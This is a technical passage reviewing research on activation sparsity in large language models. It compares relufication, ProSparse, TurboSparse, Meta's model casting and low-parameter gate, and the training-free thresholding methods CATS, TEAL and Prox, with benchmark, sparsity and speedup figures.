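
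### Why Llama stayed less sparse than Falcon

A ReLU outputs zero whenever its input is negative, both in Falcon's plain MLPs and in Llama's gated ones, so sparsity depends on how many inputs are negative. In Llama, a considerable share were positive, and the distribution of inputs hardly changed during the extra training. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore attribute the difference in sparsity between the two models to the input distribution each had learned before conversion. With only two models, which also differed in training data, they could not tell whether gating had shaped that distribution.

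If the distribution of gate values doesn't change, raising the cut-off should produce more zeros. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried ReLU(x − 1), which would remove about 95% of Llama's gate values, and reported roughly the same accuracy as with ordinary ReLU. Later attempts gained much less sparsity. *ProSparse* reports that it could not reproduce the high sparsity. In *Turbo Sparse*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured 71% sparsity for Llama-2-7B with a shifted ReLU, compared with 67% with ordinary ReLU. Lomeli and colleagues got 79% with the shift and 76% without it in a 0.81-billion-parameter model. This is probably because ordinary training does not discourage active neurons, so it can move gate values back above the new cut-off.

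### ProSparse: an L1 penalty that grows in steps

ProSparse, from Tsinghua University and partners, discourages neurons from activating by adding an L1 penalty on their activations after swapping in ReLU and training for a while. The penalty's weight, λ, starts at a small constant value, then rises smoothly in several stages, giving the model time to adapt to each increase. At the end, ProSparse raises ReLU's cut-off from zero to a small positive number, which removes the weakest remaining activations.

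Llama-2-7B reached 89.3% sparsity this way, and its average score over a range of benchmarks was 38.5%, compared with 38.0% for the original. Most of the sparsity came from the penalty, since the model was already 88.1% sparse before the cut-off moved. Increasing λ gradually improved quality. With a constant λ and the same number of training tokens, the model was about as sparse but scored 36.3%.

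The small gain over the original is not evidence that sparsity improves a model, because the training data included instruction datasets that the original Llama had not seen. The results were also mixed, as code generation rose from 16.4% to 19.4% while commonsense reasoning fell from 69.6% to 66.3%. The conversion took 89 billion tokens. With 35 billion, the model was nearly as sparse but did worse than models converted without a penalty.

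On PowerInfer, a ProSparse model without the final cut-off generated 16.3 tokens per second, 4.4 times as many as the original model on llama.cpp. Most of that speedup did not depend on the penalty. An ordinary relufied Llama-2-7B at 67% sparsity reached 11.4 tokens per second on PowerInfer, so raising sparsity to 88% made generation 1.4 times as fast.

*ProSparse* also timed GPU code that needs no predictor and so makes no prediction errors. At 89.3% sparsity, the multiplication by U ran 2.0 times as fast and the one by V 1.5 times as fast, while the gate multiplication did not speed up. If all three originally took about the same time, the whole MLP would run about 1.4 times as fast, compared with the 2.5 times that the reduction in operations would allow.

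### TurboSparse: ReLU on both branches of the gated MLP

Relufication normally changes only the gate. When Song, Xie and colleagues looked at the up branch of a relufied Llama-2-7B, they found that it still had many negative values, just as in the original model. Their activation function, dReLU, applies ReLU to both branches:

h = max(0, Gx) ⊙ max(0, Ux)

A neuron is now active only if its gate and up values are both positive. If half the up values were negative, independently of the gate, a sparsity of 67% would become about 83% before any further training. Activations can also no longer be negative, but this restriction had almost no effect in a test on two 300-million-parameter models trained from scratch: perplexity was 28.45 with dReLU and 28.48 with SiLU. When Song, Xie and colleagues then kept only the largest 10% of activations, perplexity rose to 29.19 with dReLU and to 112.36 with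 SiLU.

They converted Mistral-7B, an open gated model, by training it on another 150 billion tokens. It reached 90% sparsity, and its average score over six benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.7%. Nearly all the improvement came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 40.2% to 50.8%, probably because the team had also fine-tuned the model on mathematical word problems. The average over the other five benchmarks was 66.1% before and 66.2% after.

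Without a predictor, dReLU would save less than its sparsity suggests, because the hardware must read a neuron's weights in U to find out whether its up branch is zero. TurboSparse therefore uses predictors and runs on PowerInfer. On a desktop CPU alone, it generated 9.9 tokens per second, 2.1 times as many as the original Mistral-7B on llama.cpp. Adding a GPU with 11 gigabytes of memory raised the ratio to 4.6, but a 16-bit Mistral-7B does not fit in that memory, so llama.cpp again did part of its work on the CPU.

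### Model casting: keep SiLU above zero, cut it off below

Meta's model casting, which Lomeli and colleagues published in September 2026, is a more recent form of relufication. It changes the activation function less than replacing it with ReLU does, and the developer sets the sparsity in advance.

In 2025, some of the same researchers had tried "stochastic activations", which switch at random between ReLU and SiLU for negative inputs during pretraining to prepare the model for ReLU at inference. Models trained this way from scratch exceeded 90% sparsity, but sparsity was much lower when the switching began partway through training. The method was therefore of little use for converting existing models.

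Model casting replaces SiLU with a function called R-S+:

R-S+(x) = 0 if x < 0, and x · σ(x) if x ≥ 0

R-S+ equals SiLU for positive inputs and ReLU for negative ones. The negative values it removes are small, since SiLU never goes below about −0.28. Replacing SiLU with ordinary ReLU removes the same values and also increases the positive ones by x − x · σ(x), which is at most about 0.28. R-S+ therefore avoids half of the disturbance and still outputs zero whenever ReLU does.

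Lomeli and colleagues add an L1 penalty on the gate's output. In *ProSparse*, the researchers had to fit a curve to find out which λ leads to which sparsity. Model casting adjusts λ automatically. After each training step i, it compares the current sparsity sᵢ with the target s\*:

λᵢ₊₁ = 1.03 λᵢ if sᵢ < s\*, and λᵢ / 1.03 if sᵢ > s\*

The weight λ starts at 0.001. It doubles about every 23 steps while the model's sparsity is below the target and falls once sparsity exceeds it. With a target of 90%, sparsity on held-out text was about 89%.

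### A gate with fewer parameters

The full cost of the gate limits a standard gated MLP to a threefold saving. The second part of Lomeli and colleagues' proposal, low-parameter gating (LoPA), makes the gate cheaper. It builds the gate matrix from three smaller or simpler ones:

G = F + AB

F has the full size, n by d, but each row contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and training never changes it. Multiplying by F just copies one entry of x to each neuron, which costs almost nothing. A is n by r and B is r by d, where r is usually d/8, so multiplying by B and then by A takes r(n + d) multiply-adds instead of nd. (Lomeli and colleagues write the sum as W = G + UV, with G, U and V standing for different matrices from those of the gated MLP above.)

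AB alone would be a poor gate, because all n gate values would be combinations of only r numbers. In 0.81-billion-parameter models trained with SiLU, an AB gate with r = 256 gave a negative log-likelihood (NLL, the average prediction loss per token) of 2.167, compared with 2.152 for a full gate. Adding F lowered it to 2.151, and the position of the 1 in each row made little difference. A normalization step between B and A also keeps large models stable in training, and a second activation function on the up branch makes up for some lost flexibility.

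The parameters saved on the gate go into a wider layer. With r = 320, the MLP with d = 2,560 and n = 7,168 can grow to 9,969 neurons and still take 55 million multiply-adds when no neurons are skipped. The gate takes only 4 million of these. At 90% sparsity, the other two matrices take 5.1 million, which brings the total to 9.1 million, about 6 times fewer than with no skipping. With a standard gate, the total was 22 million, or 2.5 times fewer. If every neuron were inactive, the reduction would be almost 14 times instead of 3.

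A model needs this gate from the start of pretraining. For existing models, Lomeli and colleagues offer a version that approximates the trained gate matrix. The approximation procedure alternates between choosing the best position and sign for the single entry in each row of F and finding the best A and B for the remainder. The layer keeps its old width, so each MLP loses about 28% of its parameters. In the 0.81-billion-parameter model, this removes 21% of all parameters.

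### Results for the 0.81-billion-parameter model

Lomeli and colleagues measure training in units of 20 tokens per parameter, which for this model is roughly 20 billion tokens. They pretrained with SiLU for four units, converted the model, and trained it for five more. The dense baseline trained with SiLU for all nine units, so the comparison isolates the effect of the conversion better than the comparisons in *ReLU Strikes Back*, *ProSparse* or *Turbo Sparse*. The last column gives the theoretical saving in MLP operations.

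| Change after pretraining | Works on an existing SiLU model | Sparsity | NLL | Rise in NLL | Fewer operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense baseline) | – | – | 2.145 | – | 1.00x |
| Relufication | Yes | 76% | 2.159 | 0.65% | 2.00x |
| R-S+, no penalty | Yes | 69% | 2.153 | 0.36% | 1.84x |
| R-S+, 90% target | Yes | 89% | 2.160 | 0.68% | 2.48x |
| R-S+, 90% target, low-parameter gate | No, needs the gate from scratch | 89% | 2.165 | 0.93% | 5.83x |
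| R-S+, 90% target, approximated gate | Yes | 90% | 2.193 | 2.20% | 7.94x |

Casting at 89% sparsity and relufication at 76% have practically the same loss, since dense models of this size that differed only in their random initialization varied by about 0.002. It is less clear how much R-S+ contributed to the extra sparsity, because Lomeli and colleagues ran relufication without a penalty. The penalty probably accounts for most of the sparsity. ProSparse had already reached 89% with ordinary ReLU and an L1 penalty, and without a penalty, R-S+ was less sparse than ReLU, though its loss was slightly lower.

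The percentage increases in NLL are smaller than the corresponding increases in perplexity. A rise of 0.015 in NLL, or 0.68%, corresponds to a 1.5% rise in perplexity, and the low-parameter gate's 0.93% rise in NLL corresponds to about 2%. The difference matters when comparing these results with studies that use a 1% rise in perplexity to define critical sparsity (the highest sparsity at which quality falls by no more than a set amount).

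On twelve short tasks, the cast model scored 0.4 points lower than its baseline at the 90% target. The model with the low-parameter gate scored 0.1 points higher than a SiLU model with the same gate, a difference that is probably noise. In a 5.8-billion-parameter model, the low-parameter gate at 89% sparsity raised NLL by 0.65%, less than in the small model.

Larger models were also easier to make sparse. As models grew from 0.07 to 1.84 billion parameters, sparsity rose by 6 points without a penalty and by 10 points with λ fixed at 0.03. This supports Li and colleagues' view that sparsity increases with size more than it supports the finding in *Sparsing Law* that size hardly matters. However, the evidence comes from converted SiLU models, not models trained with ReLU.

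The approximated gate gives the largest saving and the largest loss. Much of the loss comes from having fewer parameters. A dense SiLU model trained from scratch with the same reduced parameter count had an NLL of 2.184, so the conversion itself accounts for about 0.4%.

Lomeli and colleagues also compared casting with TEAL and top-p, which skip small values without retraining. They gave the dense models used for these methods the same total training as the cast models, then adjusted each method until its NLL matched that of casting at 75% sparsity. Casting reduced the operations in a dense MLP by a factor of 2.0, and TEAL and top-p each reduced them by a factor of 1.4. With the low-parameter gate, the factors were 3.2 for casting and 1.3 for the other two. The training-free methods did worse the longer the dense model had trained. But applying them takes almost no compute, while casting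 requires a substantial training run.

### What the savings come to in practice

The speed measurements are for the 5.8-billion-parameter model at 90% sparsity, handling one token at a time.

| What the figure covers | Standard gate | Low-parameter gate |
|---|---|---|
| MLP operations, theoretical | 2.50x | 6.02x |
| MLP alone on a GPU, 32-bit numbers | 2.06x | 3.31x |
| MLP alone on a GPU, 16-bit numbers | 1.71x | 2.41x |
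| Whole model on a CPU, 32-bit numbers | 1.53x | 1.88x |

The 16-bit row is the most relevant to ordinary GPU use, since developers usually run models at that precision or lower. The gain is smaller there, possibly because the dense MLP has only half as many bytes to read, so fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time.

Lomeli and colleagues do not report GPU timings for a whole model. If the MLP layers took two thirds of the time, the 16-bit speedups would make the whole model about 1.4 times as fast with the standard gate and 1.6 times as fast with the low-parameter gate. Liu and colleagues measured an MLP share of just under half in OPT-175B, and at that share even the low-parameter gate would make the model only about 1.4 times as fast. A sixfold reduction in MLP operations would therefore give a much smaller speedup for the whole model. Lomeli and colleagues note that attention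 and other overheads take a smaller share of the time in larger models and in better-optimized software, which would increase the overall speedup.

Sparsity can be combined with quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits. On a GPU, an MLP with 8-bit weights, the low-parameter gate and 90% sparsity ran 8.1 times as fast as the dense 32-bit version. The 8-bit weights alone made it 2.8 times as fast, so sparsity and the smaller gate contributed a further factor of about 2.9. In the 0.81-billion-parameter model, the combination raised NLL by 1.57%.

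### How much extra training casting needs

The loss jumps right after the switch, and the model needs further training to bring it back to its earlier level. For models with 0.07 to 1.84 billion parameters, this took 0.75 to 1.25 units of training with R-S+ alone, 1.5 to 2 units with a target of 90%, and 1.5 to 2.75 units with the same target and the low-parameter gate. For the largest model, 2 units are about 90 billion tokens and 2.75 units are about 120 billion.

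Those amounts are large compared with the four units of pretraining, because two units add 50%. Casting would take a smaller share of the training for a model pretrained much longer, provided that recovery does not also take longer. Returning to the old loss is also a lenient standard, because a dense model would have improved with the same extra training. The table for the 0.81-billion-parameter model shows the gap that remains when both models get the same training.

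Qwen3-1.7B, an open model, is a harder test because Alibaba had already trained it far longer than Meta trained its own models. Switching it to R-S+ without further training gave 77% sparsity but ruined its predictions, raising the average NLL over nine datasets from 1.84 to 10.0. After only 2.6 billion tokens of training, the average NLL fell to 1.90. Sparsity stayed between 75% and 79%, much as Mirzadeh and colleagues would have predicted from Llama's stable gate values.

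After five units of training, the results on the nine datasets were as follows.

| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Sparsity | NLL | Fewer MLP operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1.843 | 1.00x |
| SiLU, same further training | – | 1.849 | 1.00x |
| R-S+, no penalty | 75% | 1.854 | 2.0x |
| R-S+, 90% target | 90% | 1.875 | 2.48x |
| R-S+, 90% target, approximated gate | 90% | 1.937 | 8.01x |

Compared with the SiLU model that had the same further training, casting at 90% sparsity raised NLL by 1.4%, about twice the increase in the 0.81-billion-parameter model. Stopping at 75% would have raised it by only 0.3%, so for this model most of the increase came from the last 15 percentage points of sparsity, which reduce the remaining MLP operations by about a fifth. The approximated gate saved far more computation but removed 294 million parameters, and its loss was clearly worse.

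The further training lowered Qwen3's scores more than the sparsity did. Training on Meta's data with SiLU reduced its score on twelve tasks from 51.9% to 49.4%, and casting took off another 1.6 points. The drop was largest in coding, where the score on HumanEval+, which tests whether generated programs work, fell from 39.6% to 23.8% with SiLU and to 19.5% with casting. A developer who still has the original training data might avoid most of the loss from further training, but anyone converting somebody else's model faces both losses.

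### Casting the experts of a mixture of experts

In a mixture of experts (MoE), a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs, called experts. Neurons within an expert can also be inactive, so casting could reduce computation further. Lomeli and colleagues tried it on a model whose eight experts were built from copies of the MLPs in Llama-3.2-1B, with two experts active for each token.

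| Experts per token | Activation function | Sparsity within experts | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | SiLU | – | 1.981 |
| 2 | R-S+, fixed light penalty | 59% | 2.014 |
| 2 | R-S+, 90% target | 89% | 2.064 |
| 1 | SiLU | – | 2.073 |

At 89% sparsity, NLL rose by 4.2%, about six times as much as in the dense 0.81-billion-parameter model. After four units of further training, the SiLU version had improved on the pre-conversion loss of 2.008, but none of the cast versions had returned to it. Sparsity still compared well with using fewer experts, the usual way to reduce such a model's computation. Using one expert instead of two halved the expert computation. Casting both experts at 89% sparsity cut it by a factor of 2.4 and gave a slightly lower loss than using one expert.

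Song, Xie and colleagues had reported a better outcome for Mixtral-47B, an MoE model that also uses two of eight experts. With dReLU, 85% of the neurons in its active experts were inactive, so each token used about 4% of the neurons in a layer. The average benchmark score rose from 69.3% to 71.8%. As with Mistral-7B, most of the gain came from mathematics problems, and scores fell slightly on Winogrande and three other tests. Without a SiLU version trained on the same data, there is no way to tell how much switching to dReLU reduced the model's quality. Meta's control suggests the reduction could be larger than the benchmark average implies.

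## Thresholding without retraining: CATS, TEAL and their successors

Thresholding methods don't change the weights, so they avoid the billions of tokens of further training that relufication and model casting need. Replacing SiLU with ReLU doesn't work without retraining. When Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried it on Mistral-7B in *CATS*, average accuracy on eight short question-answering tasks fell from 69.9% to 32.3%.

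### CATS: one cut-off per layer

CATS (contextually aware thresholding for sparsity) removes gate values by size instead of by sign. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a target sparsity, such as 50%.
2. Run the model on 500 samples of text and record the absolute values of the gate's output, f(Gx), in every MLP layer.
3. Set each layer's cut-off at the matching percentile. For 50% sparsity, half of the recorded values fall below it.
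4. At run time, compute the gate in full, set every value below the cut-off to zero, and read only the rows of U and columns of V that belong to the remaining neurons.

The cut-offs stay fixed after step 3, so 50% is an average and the number of active neurons varies by token. For 70% sparsity, the cut-off is about 0.15. With SiLU, this removes neurons whose gate input is between about −0.37 and 0.27, or below about −2.9. It keeps neurons with inputs between about −2.9 and −0.37, which ReLU would remove. For example, an input of −1 gives a SiLU output of −0.27, which is larger in magnitude than the cut-off.

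The table shows average accuracy on the eight tasks, with no retraining.

| Model | Original | CATS, 50% | CATS, 70% | CATS, 90% | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69.9% | 68.9% | 67.1% | 43.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 65.9% | 64.3% | 61.4% | 47.6% | 35.3% |

At 50% sparsity, perplexity rose by only about 1%, but accuracy on some tasks fell more than the average suggests. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from 77.7% to 72.6% at 50% sparsity and to 65.9% at 70%.

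On an Nvidia L40S GPU, a single MLP layer ran about 1.4 times as fast at 50% sparsity, close to the theoretical 1.5. Text generation for one user sped up by only 18% for Llama-2-7B and 21% for Mistral-7B. A 1.4-fold MLP speedup would produce these gains if the MLP layers originally took about 53% of the generation time in Llama-2-7B and 61% in Mistral-7B.

### TEAL: thresholding the input of every matrix

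CATS has to compute the whole gate and doesn't sparsify attention, so it must switch off a larger share of neurons than the share of weights it skips. In Llama-2-7B, it must switch off 56% of the neurons to skip 25% of the weights in the transformer blocks, and 90% of the neurons to skip 40% of the weights.

*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy et al., 2025) proposed TEAL, which applies sparsity to all seven weight matrices in a block, four in attention and three in the MLP. TEAL thresholds the vector entering each matrix so that the hardware can skip the matching columns, as in the second stage of relufication. In the MLP, it thresholds the layer input x before multiplying by G and U, and the product h before multiplying by V.

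A zero in x removes one input from every neuron in the layer, so every neuron still gets an approximate value. Only the second threshold, on h, switches neurons off. The "50% sparsity" reported for TEAL therefore means the hardware skips half of the weights, and it can't be compared directly with 50% inactive neurons. If TEAL removes a share s of the entries before each matrix, the MLP's work falls by a factor of 1/(1 − s). At 50%, this factor is 2, compared with 1.5 for CATS with half of the neurons inactive.

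### How much error small entries cause

The eight values from the first section's table can serve as an example of an input vector:

2.4, −0.2, 0.9, −1.6, 0.1, 0.6, −0.4, 1.3

Suppose TEAL keeps the four largest of the eight values by magnitude and drops −0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and −0.4. The squares of all eight values add up to 11.39 and the squares of the dropped ones to 0.57, or 5% of the total. If the weights are random and independent of the input, the squared error is also 5% of the output's squared length on average, so the error is about √0.05, or 22%, of the output's length. Dropping half of the entries at random would give an average squared error of 50%, or about 71% of the output's length.

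For inputs with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues derive the general formula

relative error = √(p − 2tφ(t))

where p is the share of entries dropped, t is the cut-off in standard deviations and φ is the normal density. At p = 0.5, t is 0.674 and φ(t) is 0.318, so the error is √(0.5 − 0.429), or 27%.

In Llama-3-8B, the entries of the vectors entering the attention and MLP layers are roughly normally distributed. Those of the vectors inside the layers, including h, are closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails. More of these entries are negligible, so dropping the same share does less damage. The table compares the two distributions on this basis.

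| Entries dropped | Error, normal | Error, Laplace | Error, dropped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% | 6% | 50% |
| 40% | 19% | 12% | 63% |
| 50% | 27% | 18% | 71% |
| 70% | 47% | 35% | 84% |
| 90% | 75% | 64% | 95% |

Real weights and activations are not independent, and a small entry can matter if the column it multiplies is large. The table still shows why thresholding works at 40% or 50% and fails well before 90%. A 27% error in one matrix can be tolerable because the relative error shrinks once the transformer adds the layer's output to its much larger input.

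### Dividing the sparsity between matrices

TEAL sets a separate sparsity level for each matrix by searching within each block. The search starts with no sparsity and tries a small increase in each of the block's seven matrices in turn. The increase is inversely proportional to the matrix's size, so every trial saves the same amount of memory traffic. The search keeps the increase that changes the block's output least, then repeats until the block reaches its target sparsity. For Llama-3-8B, the whole procedure takes less than an hour on one A100.

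The resulting sparsity is highest for V, then G, then U. This fits the error table, since V receives h, the vector with the sharper peak. At 50% sparsity, Llama-3-8B's average score was 63.4% with the search, compared with 62.7% with equal sparsity everywhere.

### TEAL's results at 40% and 50%

The scores below are averages over six tasks, and the speedups are for one user at a time. The A6000 is a workstation GPU with slower memory than the A100. Cells with two figures give the results at 40% sparsity, then 50%.

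| Model | Original score | Score with TEAL | Speedup, A6000 | Speedup, A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 56.5% | 55.5% / 54.3% | 1.53x / 1.78x | 1.31x / 1.40x |
| Llama-2-13B | 62.0% | 61.3% / 60.4% | 1.52x / 1.80x | 1.34x / 1.45x |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.1% | 66.2% / 63.4% | 1.42x / 1.63x | 1.25x / 1.33x |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.4% | 79.3% / 78.3% | 1.31x / 1.49x | 1.32x / 1.37x |

Skipping half of the weights would ideally double the speed. TEAL falls short partly because it leaves the model's final matrix dense. This matters more for Llama-3-8B because its vocabulary is larger. TEAL's GPU code also has overhead, and with no sparsity it was 7% to 9% slower than the baseline on the A100.

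Llama-3-8B lost much more than the older Llama-2-7B. Its perplexity rose from 5.87 to 6.21 at 40% sparsity and to 6.67 at 50%, an increase of 14%. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues point out that quantization also works less well on newer models, which were trained on more data. Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems, fell from 49.8% to 43.8% at 40% sparsity and to 38.1% at 50%, a large drop that is not visible in the average.

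Thresholding the first few tokens did far more damage than thresholding later ones, because attention gives the first tokens unusually high weight. In these tests, TEAL therefore thresholded only the second half of the text for tasks that score a given text, and only the generated answer for GSM8K.

A little fine-tuning doesn't raise the limit much. At 70% sparsity, training on 30 million tokens reduced Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 13.4 to 9.9, still far above the original 5.87. At 50% sparsity, it made almost no difference.

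### Which activation to threshold

A gated MLP has four vectors that a method could threshold: the layer input x, the gate f(Gx), the up-projection Ux, and h, the product of the gate and the up-projection. CATS thresholds the gate, and TEAL thresholds x and h. COUNTDOWN (Cheon and Kang, 2025) has a training-free version that thresholds the up-projection. This version computes Ux in full and skips parts of G and the down-projection V, which *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as the mirror image of CATS.

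The choice determines what the hardware can skip. In the table, s is the share of entries set to zero.

| Vector thresholded | Computed in full | Partly skipped | Share of MLP work saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer input x | V | G, U | 2s/3 |
| Gate (CATS) | G | U, V | 2s/3 |
| Up-projection (COUNTDOWN) | U | G, V | 2s/3 |
| Product h, computed exactly | G, U | V | s/3 |
| Product h, predicted in advance | None | G, U, V | s, less the predictor's cost |
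| Both x and h (TEAL) | None | G, U, V | s |

The product of a neuron's gate and up-projection values is the best measure of its contribution, because it multiplies the neuron's output vector. Ranking neurons by either value alone can drop the wrong ones. Suppose one neuron has a gate value of 0.2 and an up value of 3, and another has 1.5 and 0.1. Their products are 0.6 and 0.15, so the first matters more, but ranking by the gate would drop it first. Ranking by the up-projection would get this pair right but others wrong. However, computing the product takes two thirds of the MLP's work.

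### Critical sparsity by model family and size

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) measures how much sparsity each vector tolerates in 13 models, using a rule called top-p. Top-p keeps entries, starting with the largest in absolute value, until their absolute values add up to at least a share p of the total. In the eight-value example, the absolute values add up to 7.5. With p = 0.8 the kept entries must reach 6.0, so top-p keeps four, whose absolute values of 2.4, 1.6, 1.3 and 0.9 add up to 6.2. Unlike a fixed threshold, it would keep the same four if all eight values were halved. It also needs no sample text to set cut-offs. Szatkowski and colleagues did not time top-p.

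At critical sparsity, accuracy, averaged here over nine tasks, falls by at most 1% of its original value. The table gives the results in percent, and all columns except the last are for pretrained models. "All inputs" means thresholding both x and h, as TEAL does in the MLP.

| Model | Product | All inputs | Layer input | Gate | Up-projection | Product, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
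| Gemma3-1B | 50 | 35 | 29 | 23 | 33 | 50 |
| Gemma3-4B | 59 | 40 | 35 | 29 | 40 | 63 |
| Gemma3-12B | 69 | 53 | 43 | 42 | 42 | 79 |
| Gemma3-27B | 74 | 66 | 51 | 53 | 42 | 84 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 44 | 31 | 28 | 27 | 29 | 45 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 50 | 35 | 36 | 26 | 37 | 58 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 52 | 39 | 37 | 28 | 31 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47 | 37 | 42 | 17 | 29 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50 | 41 | 40 | 26 | 36 | 53 |
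| Qwen2.5-3B | 71 | 50 | 39 | 40 | 43 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 52 | 48 | 37 | 43 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72 | 55 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66 | 59 | 54 | 40 | 52 | 69 |

The product tolerates the most sparsity in every model. The gate tolerates no more than the layer input in most models, even though SiLU and GELU shrink many gate values towards zero. This is a disadvantage for CATS, because thresholding the gate also saves less work at the same sparsity. For Llama3.1-8B, thresholding the gate at its critical sparsity saves 19% of the MLP's work, while thresholding all inputs saves 39%. Thresholding the product would save 52% with a perfect predictor that required no computation, but only 17% if the hardware had to compute the product first.

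Larger models generally tolerate more sparsity. For the product, Gemma and Llama follow this trend closely, but Qwen does not. Its 3B model tolerates more sparsity than its 7B, and its 14B more than its 32B. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen's depth and width grow unevenly from one size to the next. Some of the variation may also be noise, since 1% of an average accuracy is a small margin.

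Critical sparsity also varied a lot between tasks, so a cut-off that is safe for one kind of text may be too high for another. Szatkowski and colleagues take this as a reason not to calibrate thresholds on sample text, which is how CATS and TEAL set theirs. In two mixture-of-experts models, the variation between tasks was much smaller, and individual experts tolerated about as much sparsity as ordinary MLPs.

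### Why the same study gives both 40% and 79%

Lomeli and colleagues cite this study for a critical sparsity of "at most 40% for an 8B model" and say that model casting raises the figure to nearly 90%. The study also reports 78.77% for Gemma3-12B, which is almost twice as high although the model is only 50% larger.

The two figures measure different things. The 78.77% is for the product in the instruction-tuned Gemma3-12B. Lomeli and colleagues don't name the vector behind their 40%, but the closest match is the 38.97% for all inputs in the pretrained Llama3.1-8B. Of the 40-point difference, 17 points come from thresholding all inputs instead of the product (78.8% to 61.5%), 9 from using the pretrained Gemma3-12B (61.5% to 52.5%) and 14 from switching to Llama3.1-8B (52.5% to 39.0%).

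The 90% for casting counts zeros in the gate, so the comparable figure for Llama3.1-8B is 28%, which makes the advantage of casting look larger. But Lomeli and colleagues allow a 1% rise in NLL instead of a 1% fall in accuracy, and their models have 0.81 and 5.8 billion parameters. Their comparison of casting with TEAL and top-p at equal NLL is a better guide to the difference.

### Rotating the activations first

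Some methods change the activations before thresholding them. Lomeli and colleagues mention two from 2025, R-Sparse and La RoSA, and La RoSA does it by rotation. Multiplying x by a rotation matrix R and the weights by its inverse leaves the result unchanged:

Wx = (WR⁻¹)(Rx)

The rotated vector may have more entries near zero. For example, dropping either entry of the vector (1, 1) removes half of its squared length. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), and dropping the second entry then removes none of it. Activations vary from token to token, so a single rotation can only concentrate them on average. A developer can rotate a matrix's input this way but can't do the same to h before computing it, because the gated MLP multiplies the gate and the up-projection entry by entry.

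Szatkowski and colleagues put the practical speedups of CATS, TEAL and La RoSA at roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times. They note that speculative decoding, in which a faster model drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together, can make generation up to four times as fast without changing the output.

### Prox: a rough estimate followed by an exact calculation

Prox, from 2026, is designed to provide the benefit of using the product without computing it in full. Liu, Chen and colleagues first tested an ideal case, using the exact product and ignoring the computation needed to obtain it. Keeping only the 30% of neurons with the largest products raised perplexity by less than 3% in most models. A method only has to identify those neurons, so a rough estimate of the product is enough if it ranks neurons well.

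Prox makes the estimate with 4-bit copies of G and U, and drops the small entries of x. It then computes the selected neurons exactly with the original weights. This is similar to Deja Vu, except that the predictor is a compressed copy of the layer and needs no training. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the estimated and exact selections overlapped by 82% on average.

The estimate takes up part of the saving. Let s₁ be the share of input entries dropped for the estimate and s₂ the share of neurons skipped afterwards. Liu, Chen and colleagues count a multiplication with 4-bit weights as a third of an ordinary one, so the share of MLP work saved is

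s₂ − (2/9)(1 − s₁)

To save 60%, Prox skips 70% of the neurons and drops 55% of the input entries when making the estimate. To save 70%, it skips about 77% of the neurons and drops 70% of the input entries.

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared four methods on ten models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, thresholding only the MLP layers. Sparsity here means the share of MLP work saved. By this measure, CATS and COUNTDOWN must switch off 60% of neurons to reach 40% sparsity, and they cannot reach 70%. The table shows accuracy on six tasks, averaged over the ten models. Without sparsity, the average was 71.6%.

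| MLP work saved | CATS | COUNTDOWN | TEAL | Prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59.2% | 68.6% | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 64.8% | 68.7% | 69.9% |
| 60% | 30.7% | 50.1% | 66.4% | 68.8% |
| 70% | – | – | 57.4% | 65.2% |

COUNTDOWN did much better than CATS, so the up-projection appears to be better than the gate for choosing neurons in these models. TEAL and Prox were close at 40% sparsity, and the gap widened as sparsity increased. TEAL feeds its approximate values into the rest of the network, while Prox uses them only to choose neurons. When Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the exact calculation from Prox and passed on the estimates, Qwen3-8B's score at 70% sparsity fell from 68.6% to 44.3%.

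On an A6000 with one user, Prox made generation 1.51 to 1.99 times as fast at 60% to 70% sparsity. TEAL was about equally fast at 70%, so Prox's advantage is accuracy. Prox also worked alongside sparse attention. With a 32,000-token context, sparse attention alone made Qwen3-8B 1.72 times as fast, and adding Prox at 60% sparsity raised this to 2.62 times. Scores on two long-context benchmarks fell by 2% to 3.4%.

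The highest speedups still clearly reduce quality. At 70% sparsity, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 71.1% to 58.7% and Llama-3-8B's from 70.1% to 63.4%, while Gemma3-12B lost only about 3 points. With Prox, eight of the ten models keep at least 99% of their original score at 40% sparsity, two at 50%, one at 60% and none at 70%. With TEAL, five do at 40% and none at 50%. By that standard, Prox raised the sparsity limit only slightly for most models, and its main advantage is that quality falls more slowly beyond that limit. The 4-bit copies also add about 12% to weight memory, and the GPU code handles only one request at a time.

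## Spark Transformer and Gemma 3n: top-k built into pretraining

Thresholding damages a finished model because the model learned to use its small activations. Applying top-k masking throughout pretraining avoids this mismatch and lets developers set the sparsity in advance. Li and colleagues trained T5 this way in 2022 with little loss of quality. At the scale of current models, however, plain top-k masking slows training and can leave it with too little gradient signal.

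The slowness comes from finding the k largest values. Sorting 13,824 activations, the number in one MLP layer of the model discussed below, takes about 190,000 comparisons, far fewer than the layer's 64 million multiply-adds. However, GPUs and TPUs are fast at matrix multiplication but inefficient at sorting. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the approximate top-k function in JAX, Google's machine-learning library. Training took more than ten times as long as without top-k, even when the function had to find only half of the true top values.

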